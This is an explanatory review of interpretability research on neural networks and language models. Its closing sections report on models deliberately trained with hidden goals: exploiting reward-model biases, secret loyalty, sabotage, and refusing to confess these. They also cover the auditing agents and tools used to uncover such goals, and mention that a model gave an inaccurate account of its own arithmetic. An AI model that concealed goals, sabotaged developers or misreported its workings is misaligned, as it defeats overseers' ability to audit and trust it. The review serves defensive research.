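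The algorithm that stores only the first item scored about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the map, because further experiments indicated that the hidden states contained the first item and that extracting it required a larger map. If they are right, the score is not evidence that the test can still reject a wrong algorithm.

They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of four models with between 31 and 410 million parameters, only the two largest had learned the task. Yet with nonlinear maps, the algorithm aligned with all four models, and perfectly with untrained versions of every size. The proof does not cover all of these results,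 because it assumes that the network can do the task.

A perfect score therefore means little unless we know how powerful the map was. Linear maps gave more believable results here. In the largest model, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, and was nearly perfect only at the end.

### How hard circuits are to find

Starting from the circuit avoids alignment maps, but the number of possible circuits becomes a problem. Four hidden units have 15 non-empty subsets, 30 have more than a billion, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether a method could avoid checking them all in multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks also used in transformers.

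They defined a sufficient circuit as a set of connected units that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, on given inputs ("local") or on all possible inputs ("global"). Finding one below a given size is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a power of the network's size, unless the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

| What an investigator asks for | Result for given inputs |
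|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | Hard |
| The number of sufficient circuits | Hard |
| A small set of units whose ablation changes the output | Hard |
| A small set of units that meets every sufficient circuit | Hard |
| Units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Easy |
| A sufficient circuit with one unit known to be essential to it | Easy |

The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Settling for a circuit close to the smallest size does not remove the difficulty either, since Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation. The global version of the search for a sufficient circuit is in an even harder complexity class, which they think partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) is an earlier paper on similar problems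 in abstract models of neural circuits, including the search for the smallest sub-circuit that can still show the same behaviour.

Early physiologists could carry out only one of the two easy requests, finding selective units, and Morcos and colleagues showed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. Finding a circuit with one essential unit is more useful. One way to do this is to remove units one at a time until the behaviour breaks, then put the last one back. In the exclusive-or network with spare copies, the behaviour continues after the spare A is removed but breaks when the other A is removed. Putting that A back leaves a circuit of one A, which is known to be essential, and two Bs, one of which is superfluous.

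Common automated methods also remove one component at a time and keep the removal if the behaviour hardly changes. These methods can leave unnecessary components in place. For example, a network might have two extra units that are always on, one adding 5 to the output's total and the other subtracting 5. Removing either one alone ruins the behaviour, so the method keeps both, although removing them together would do no harm. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

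Worst-case hardness results of this kind rule out a fast method that always works, but any particular network may be easy, and small ones can still be searched completely. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have some structure that makes their circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree with one another or return unfaithful circuits. They also proved that the local search can be translated into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that is hard in the worst case but has good software for solving it.

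The results also do not cover interpretation. Someone given the smallest circuit would still have to work out what it does. But a good hypothesis about the algorithm could make the search for the circuit much easier by suggesting which units to try, and the proofs do not cover searches guided in this way.

### Choosing among explanations that pass

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues' proof is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues also recommend this when there is reason to believe a network encodes the relevant information linearly. But then a successful test cannot also be evidence for that belief. They were inclined to think the language model's encoding was linear because the linear maps' scores tracked its performance, but admitted they could not justify this formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy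 on the task, so even linear maps may have been supplying part of the answer.

Researchers could instead allow any map but prefer simple ones, though it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activity, because a powerful probe may learn to compute the variable rather than read it. They proposed several ways to penalise complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the debate.

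Testing on new inputs seems more promising, because a lookup table should fail on anything that isn't in it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the nonlinear map no longer worked well. The maps had passed their earlier tests, which used new sentences but familiar names. The new inputs therefore have to differ in a way that is relevant to the proposed algorithm, and an investigator has to decide which differences are relevant.

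Sun and Toneva suggest accepting that an explanation may have many forms, and asking only whether two networks share one. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact.
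2. Check whether a network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. "Similar" means that a linear transformation can turn one set of states into the other.
3. Repeat this many times in both directions. If the networks share an algorithm, each network's own variant should win only about half the time, and congruity is close to 1. If the variant always wins, congruity is 0.

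They calibrated the score on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected similarities between algorithms of the same type.

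They then studied language models that complete sentences with the right name, as in Sutter and colleagues' test. Earlier researchers had found that models in the Pythia family use one circuit for this and GPT-2 models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families. If a large model and a small one share an algorithm, an investigator could study the small one and apply the explanation to both.

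This is a sensible way to avoid counting relabelled versions of one explanation, such as the 16 versions of "A and not B", as rivals. But the earlier problems remain. The score measures similarity by linear transformations, so it relies on much the same assumption as restricting the maps. Making the variants requires already knowing the circuit, and a high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm.

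### Tiny networks without a full explanation

All these replies are about choosing between existing explanations. For some networks with a few hundred parameters, researchers do not yet have even one complete explanation. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of such small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. The task of each network is known, and anyone can inspect all its weights.

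ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number x at a time and update their hidden units h by the rule

new h = max(0, W h + w x),

where W and w are weights. After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position. With d hidden units and n numbers, this takes d + d² + dn parameters.

| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
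|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC's analysis of the smallest network led to a version with simpler weights that never makes a mistake. When this version reads a number, one hidden unit computes the new number minus the old one, and the other computes the old minus the new, with negative results set to zero. For the list 3, 5, the units' values are 3 and 0 after the first number and 2 and 0 after the second. The score for the first position is the first unit's value minus the second's, here 2, and the score for the second position is −2. The network therefore picks the first position, which is correct because 3 is the second-largest number.

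ARC requires more than a description like this for "full understanding". An explanation should yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. Its total surprise should also be no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to produce the network. ARC calculates this total by counting one bit for each yes-or-no check that could have gone either way, then adding whatever surprise remains in the network's accuracy after the explanation. For the network with ten parameters, the checks came to about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for the bits of selection.

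That analysis relied mostly on examining every region of inputs in which the network behaves linearly. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this is infeasible for ten numbers. ARC instead looked for units with recognisable roles. In the network with 432 parameters, one unit approximately holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number exceeds it. Other units help compute the maximum with one position left out, which is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest.

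These descriptions follow from the weights and make sense given the task. ARC used the idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but that network has 22 hidden units, and most of the trained network's 16 units have no counterpart in it. Only five of those 16 have connections sparse enough to read this way. The descriptions are also approximate, and ARC could not say how their errors combine.

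In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, one reader described the signals reaching four units with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but the reader only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour and had not studied the other units. Another contributor to the discussion found that the network encodes positions along a spiral in its hidden states, with a small correction that depends on which of the two largest numbers came first. In reply, ARC asked for an estimate of the accuracy that deduces the correlations from the weights rather than just observing them.

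ARC's standard is unusually strict, and few explanations in neuroscience would meet it. Wu and colleagues also judged an explanation by what it implies about accuracy, but they required a proven guarantee, whereas ARC would accept an estimate. ARC's open challenge is to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as precisely as running it on random lists would, using the same amount of computing. ARC would regard even that as a major breakthrough.

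## Language models: tracing a known behaviour and finding a hidden one

ARC can state the task of each of its small networks in a sentence. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), but this description fits everything the model writes, so it does not help anyone work out what a particular part does. Researchers therefore usually choose a behaviour first, such as finishing a rhyme or adding two numbers, and look for the parts that produce it. They cannot start this way if they want to know whether a model has learned something that nobody has noticed.

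### From neurons to features

A model's neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Researchers therefore look for features. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes features as interpretable properties that a network encodes, and formally defines them as directions in the space of its activity.

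A made-up example with two neurons and three concepts shows the difference.

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Feature A: max(0, n₁ + n₂) | Feature B: max(0, n₂ − n₁) | Feature C: max(0, n₁ − n₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Someone who recorded only neuron 1 could not tell A from C, but each feature responds to one concept. The features work only if the concepts rarely occur together. If B and C are both present and their effects add, both neurons have an activity of −1 and all three features are zero.

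In a real model nobody knows these combinations in advance, so researchers train an additional network to find them. One type, a transcoder, imitates the layers that process information at each position in the text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the equations as

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc) and predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec,

where h is the layer's input, f is an activation function, and training sets the weights W and b. Training also keeps most entries of z at zero for any given input. Each entry is a feature. To label one, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the tokens it directly makes more or less likely. These are roughly its receptive field and the part of its projective field that reaches the output.

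### How GPT-2 chooses a name

Before features became the usual units of study, researchers traced circuits of attention heads that carry information from one part of a text to another. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small on the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues later used. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because a simple algorithm solves it: list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

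Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, replacing one head's signals at a time with signals from a sentence with three unrelated names. They found heads that copy a name to the output, heads that turn the copying heads away from the repeated name, and heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit had 26 heads, including some that the algorithm gives no reason to expect, such as backup heads that copy the name only when the usual ones are missing, and heads that lower the score of the correct name. The circuit failed the most demanding of their tests.

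*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the algorithm by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm would remove both. The model still gave "Mary" the higher score about 89% of the time. More surprisingly, the circuit alone did better than the whole model. The table gives the correct name's average lead over the wrong one in logits, which are the model's raw scores for each token.

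| Times "Mary" occurs | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

This result came from how researchers test a circuit alone, which is to replace the signals outside it with averages. The heads that detect repetition then received information about only one name, the second "John", so they could flag no other. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the changed sentences, they found all the same heads with some additional connections. The heads therefore generalised to the changed sentences better than the published account of what they do.

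Even on the original task, one algorithm may not cover every sentence. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that GPT-2's circuits fall into two groups, depending on which name comes first. An important copying head belongs to both groups but receives different signals in each. When the correct name comes second in the opening clause, several heads mark it as the second item of a pair. That cue doesn't help when the correct name comes first, and the circuit relies instead on more general signs of parallel structure.

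Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, questioned whether there is a single circuit to find. They searched GPT-2 repeatedly, penalising each search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the sub-networks they found had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each chose the correct name every time. They also found a sub-network with just three connections. None of the three was indispensable, because a search that excluded any one of them still found a good alternative.

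It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both of the larger sub-networks. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller of the two and kept everything else, including 1,193 of the other sub-network's connections, the model chose the correct name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. The other sub-network may therefore work only when the rest of the model is inactive, although losing the 96 connections the two share could also explain the failure.

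The circuit is now too well known to be a fair test of AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system that reports it correctly may be recalling the published result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 describes the circuit when asked, including the numbers of particular heads.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can affect several later layers, with 30 million features in all. For each prompt, they proceeded as follows:

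1. Build a replacement model from the active features. Add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and copy the original model's attention patterns.
2. Calculate how strongly each feature affects the others and the output. The result is an attribution graph.
3. Remove the weak connections, then label the remaining features and group those with related meanings.
4. Suppress or boost these groups in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

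For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a group of features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

To study how the model writes rhyming verse, the researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. If so, features for the rhyme and for the meaning would combine just before the final word.

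The attribution graph instead led back to the newline between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" were active there, and they activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

Interventions supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In another poem, the model followed a line about moonlight with "Illuminating the peaceful night". After they added a feature for "green" at the newline, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention had an effect only at the newline.

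The researchers already knew that the model could rhyme, so their first hypothesis was about how it did so. They discovered that they were wrong because the graph covered every position in the text. If they had examined only the position before "rabbit", they might have found the model combining rhyme and meaning there, as they expected.

Lindsey and colleagues state considerable limits to their method. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The graphs also do not explain why attention heads attend where they do. The procedure itself guarantees some of the agreement between graphs and interventions, so they gave most weight to changes in the model's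 output.

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they looked for planning in models with public weights. Hanna and Ameisen proposed a strict definition of planning with two conditions. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning). For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this is not backward planning unless that representation also causes the next word, "is", which the model could predict without knowing the capital.

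Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The correct choice depends on the word after it, "accountant". Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. It had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article, and suppressing such features made "an" less likely.

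In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the steering had also fitted the earlier words of the second line to the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model complete them, still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about as often from the original lines as from the steered ones, so the earlier words in the steered lines had not made that rhyme easier to reach.

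Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what models represent at the newline with what they use. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a simple probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the newline. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the other rhyme. Almost none switched in the other models, because those models kept using the last word of the first line.

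| Model | Rhyme detectable at the newline | Effect of changing the newline's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | In about half of the poems | Strong |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Strong |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost none |

Five attention heads account for most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B. They move information about the rhyme from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, shows no such transfer, so size alone does not explain the difference.

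*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported that two much smaller models reproduce the planning site found in Claude. In July 2026 Jacopin corrected this, reporting that his interventions worked only at the last token before the rhyming word and that intervening at the newline had no effect. This is close to the improvisation Lindsey and colleagues originally expected. *What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models, but this alone does not establish backward planning.

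There is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its poems, but the evidence for language models in general is mixed. As with the two codes for locating sounds, different mechanisms produce similar behaviour, and a reader could not tell from the couplets which one a model had used.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. This method is also an obvious first hypothesis about how the model does addition.

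The attribution graph contained two parallel pathways instead. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 and for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither pathway determines the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The method needs no separate step for carrying, because the estimate already covers the whole sum.

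To identify these features, Lindsey and colleagues recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Plotted against the two numbers, the activity of a feature for the last digit forms a regular grid, and the activity of a feature for an approximate sum forms a diagonal band. Physiologists would call this tuning, and it is informative here because the researchers knew the task was addition and could test every pair.

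The last-digit feature also appeared in text that contained no written sum. In one text, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature therefore has the same role in a citation as in an arithmetic problem. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition remains unexplained.

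The researchers also traced the conversation in which the model described its method, and found the same two pathways behind the answer 95. The model's description of its calculation was therefore wrong. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate route. Anthropic notes that people, similarly, cannot report all the details of how their own brains work. An investigator can use a model's account of itself as a hypothesis, but has to test it.

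### A model with a hidden goal

In these cases, the researchers knew what the model did and had to find out how. In an auditing game, someone trains a model to have an undesirable goal or habit, and an investigator has to find out what it is.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues created in 2025 with a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues added fictional research to the training data about what reward models prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to act on some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on preferences it had not been trained to act on, for example by adding a rhyme about the task itself to its poems. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy rather than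 a list of habits.

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside this model and found a feature for the biases in the fictional research. It was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried. When they presented the same text without the format of a conversation, it was active in only one. Suppressing this and related features had large effects:

| Behaviour | Before | After suppressing the features |
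|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the task to a poem | 48% | 12% |
| Advising the user to call the emergency services after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same question | 56% | 0% |

By contrast, the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient mainly through pathways for recipes that do not involve the bias features. Training had apparently produced a fixed habit alongside the general goal. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables".

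These results explain how the goal affects the model's answers, but Lindsey and colleagues did not discover the goal this way. They knew about it and the fictional research before they looked for the features. An investigator without that knowledge who compared the model's conversations with one another could easily miss the main feature, because it is active in all of them. Comparing the model with others that lack the goal might reveal more.

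*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes such a comparison. The researchers planted three objectives in models from two families: promoting an invented brand of dessert, defending ancient astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then trained a new sparse autoencoder on the part of each model's activity that features from a set of reference models could not account for. In all six runs, the feature for the planted objective ranked first. For the dessert, the texts that most strongly activated this feature contained the brand's name.

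An investigator could thus read a description of the objective from the features. But the ranking was based on comparing prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that did not, so the researchers already had to know when the behaviour occurs. Someone without that knowledge would first need to find prompts that bring out the objective.

### Automated audits

Researchers now often give this search to AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that Anthropic also tested an agent on a full audit of an intentionally misaligned model.

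Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison of methods in *AuditBench*. They implanted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They made four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total. One pair learned the behaviour from example conversations and the other from documents describing it. They then used a different method to train each model in a pair not to confess.

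The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation and had one additional tool in each condition. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
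| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

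The best tools worked on the model's behaviour and needed no access to its internal activity. The helper was effective because it tried many varied prompts, which the agent did not do well by itself. Internal tools helped somewhat with models that had learned from documents and then had the milder training against confessing, where their average success was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from examples. Sparse autoencoders, which produce features like those in the other studies, gave little benefit on any type of model.

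The agent was part of the problem. Some tools produced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but the agent underused them, could not tell useful output from noise, or failed to turn the useful output into a hypothesis. The internal tools also mostly examined the model's responses to 50 general prompts, which may not activate the features for a behaviour that appears only in special situations. A better agent or better prompts might therefore change the ranking.

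No tool was best for every behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and a tendency to defer to users in 17. With the other agent's transcripts, it identified them in 37 and 41 runs. Models that had learned from documents were much easier to audit than the rest, so success on them may be weak evidence about models that acquire a goal in some other way.

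The agent in these tests also knew there was something to find. In a real audit there may be nothing, so false alarms matter. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, then had a person working with an automated agent audit these and two other models. The audit identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. But the three had not learned to conceal their sabotage, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that audit results can depend on the context an automated auditor receives.

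### Complete accounts or practical questions

In a 2025 review of open problems, Lee Sharkey and colleagues divide the task of explaining a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Each step remains difficult in language models.

A model can be decomposed into features in more than one way. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same kind of activity can produce different sets of features, although each set as a whole covers much the same directions. A single feature may therefore depend partly on the tool used to find it.

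Descriptions vary in quality. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe thousands of signals that pass between parts of three models, then tested whether each description could be used to distinguish texts that strongly activate the signal from random texts. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Validation can also mislead, as it did when the GPT-2 circuit outperformed the whole model.

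Researchers disagree about whether to solve these problems in general or only as far as a particular purpose requires. The ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a whole network from its parts, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that most current research covers only fragments of this. One strategy is to make the network simpler. In 2025 OpenAI trained weight-sparse models, in which most connection strengths are zero, so each unit has few connections to trace. Work by Lappalainen and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, since sparser wiring made unit activity easier to predict in the digit-recognition networks they copied. But an explanation of a sparse model does not necessarily apply to an ordinary model that behaves the same way.

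Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a different kind of foundation, a mathematical theory of training that predicts overall statistics instead of describing every part. They liken this theory to physics and liken mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect each to support the other. Such a theory might explain why networks develop features at all, but it would not be meant to identify which goal a particular model has learned.

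Other researchers start from a practical question, such as whether a model is hiding something, and use whatever method answers it. Audits are the best example, because success is easy to measure and researchers can quickly see when a method does not help. AuditBench showed that sparse autoencoders performed poorly, which case studies of successes could not have done. Lindsey and colleagues fall between the two approaches, since they want to understand models broadly but think the best test of a method, as of a microscope, is what researchers discover with it.

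The practical approach has made more progress on large models, but it has been tested only on behaviours that researchers thought to implant. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is hidden. A complete account could in principle rule out a hidden goal, but researchers have explained only tiny networks anywhere near that completely. Hanna and Ameisen note that even partial accounts based on features are rare for open models with more than eight billion parameters, because few people have trained transcoders for them.
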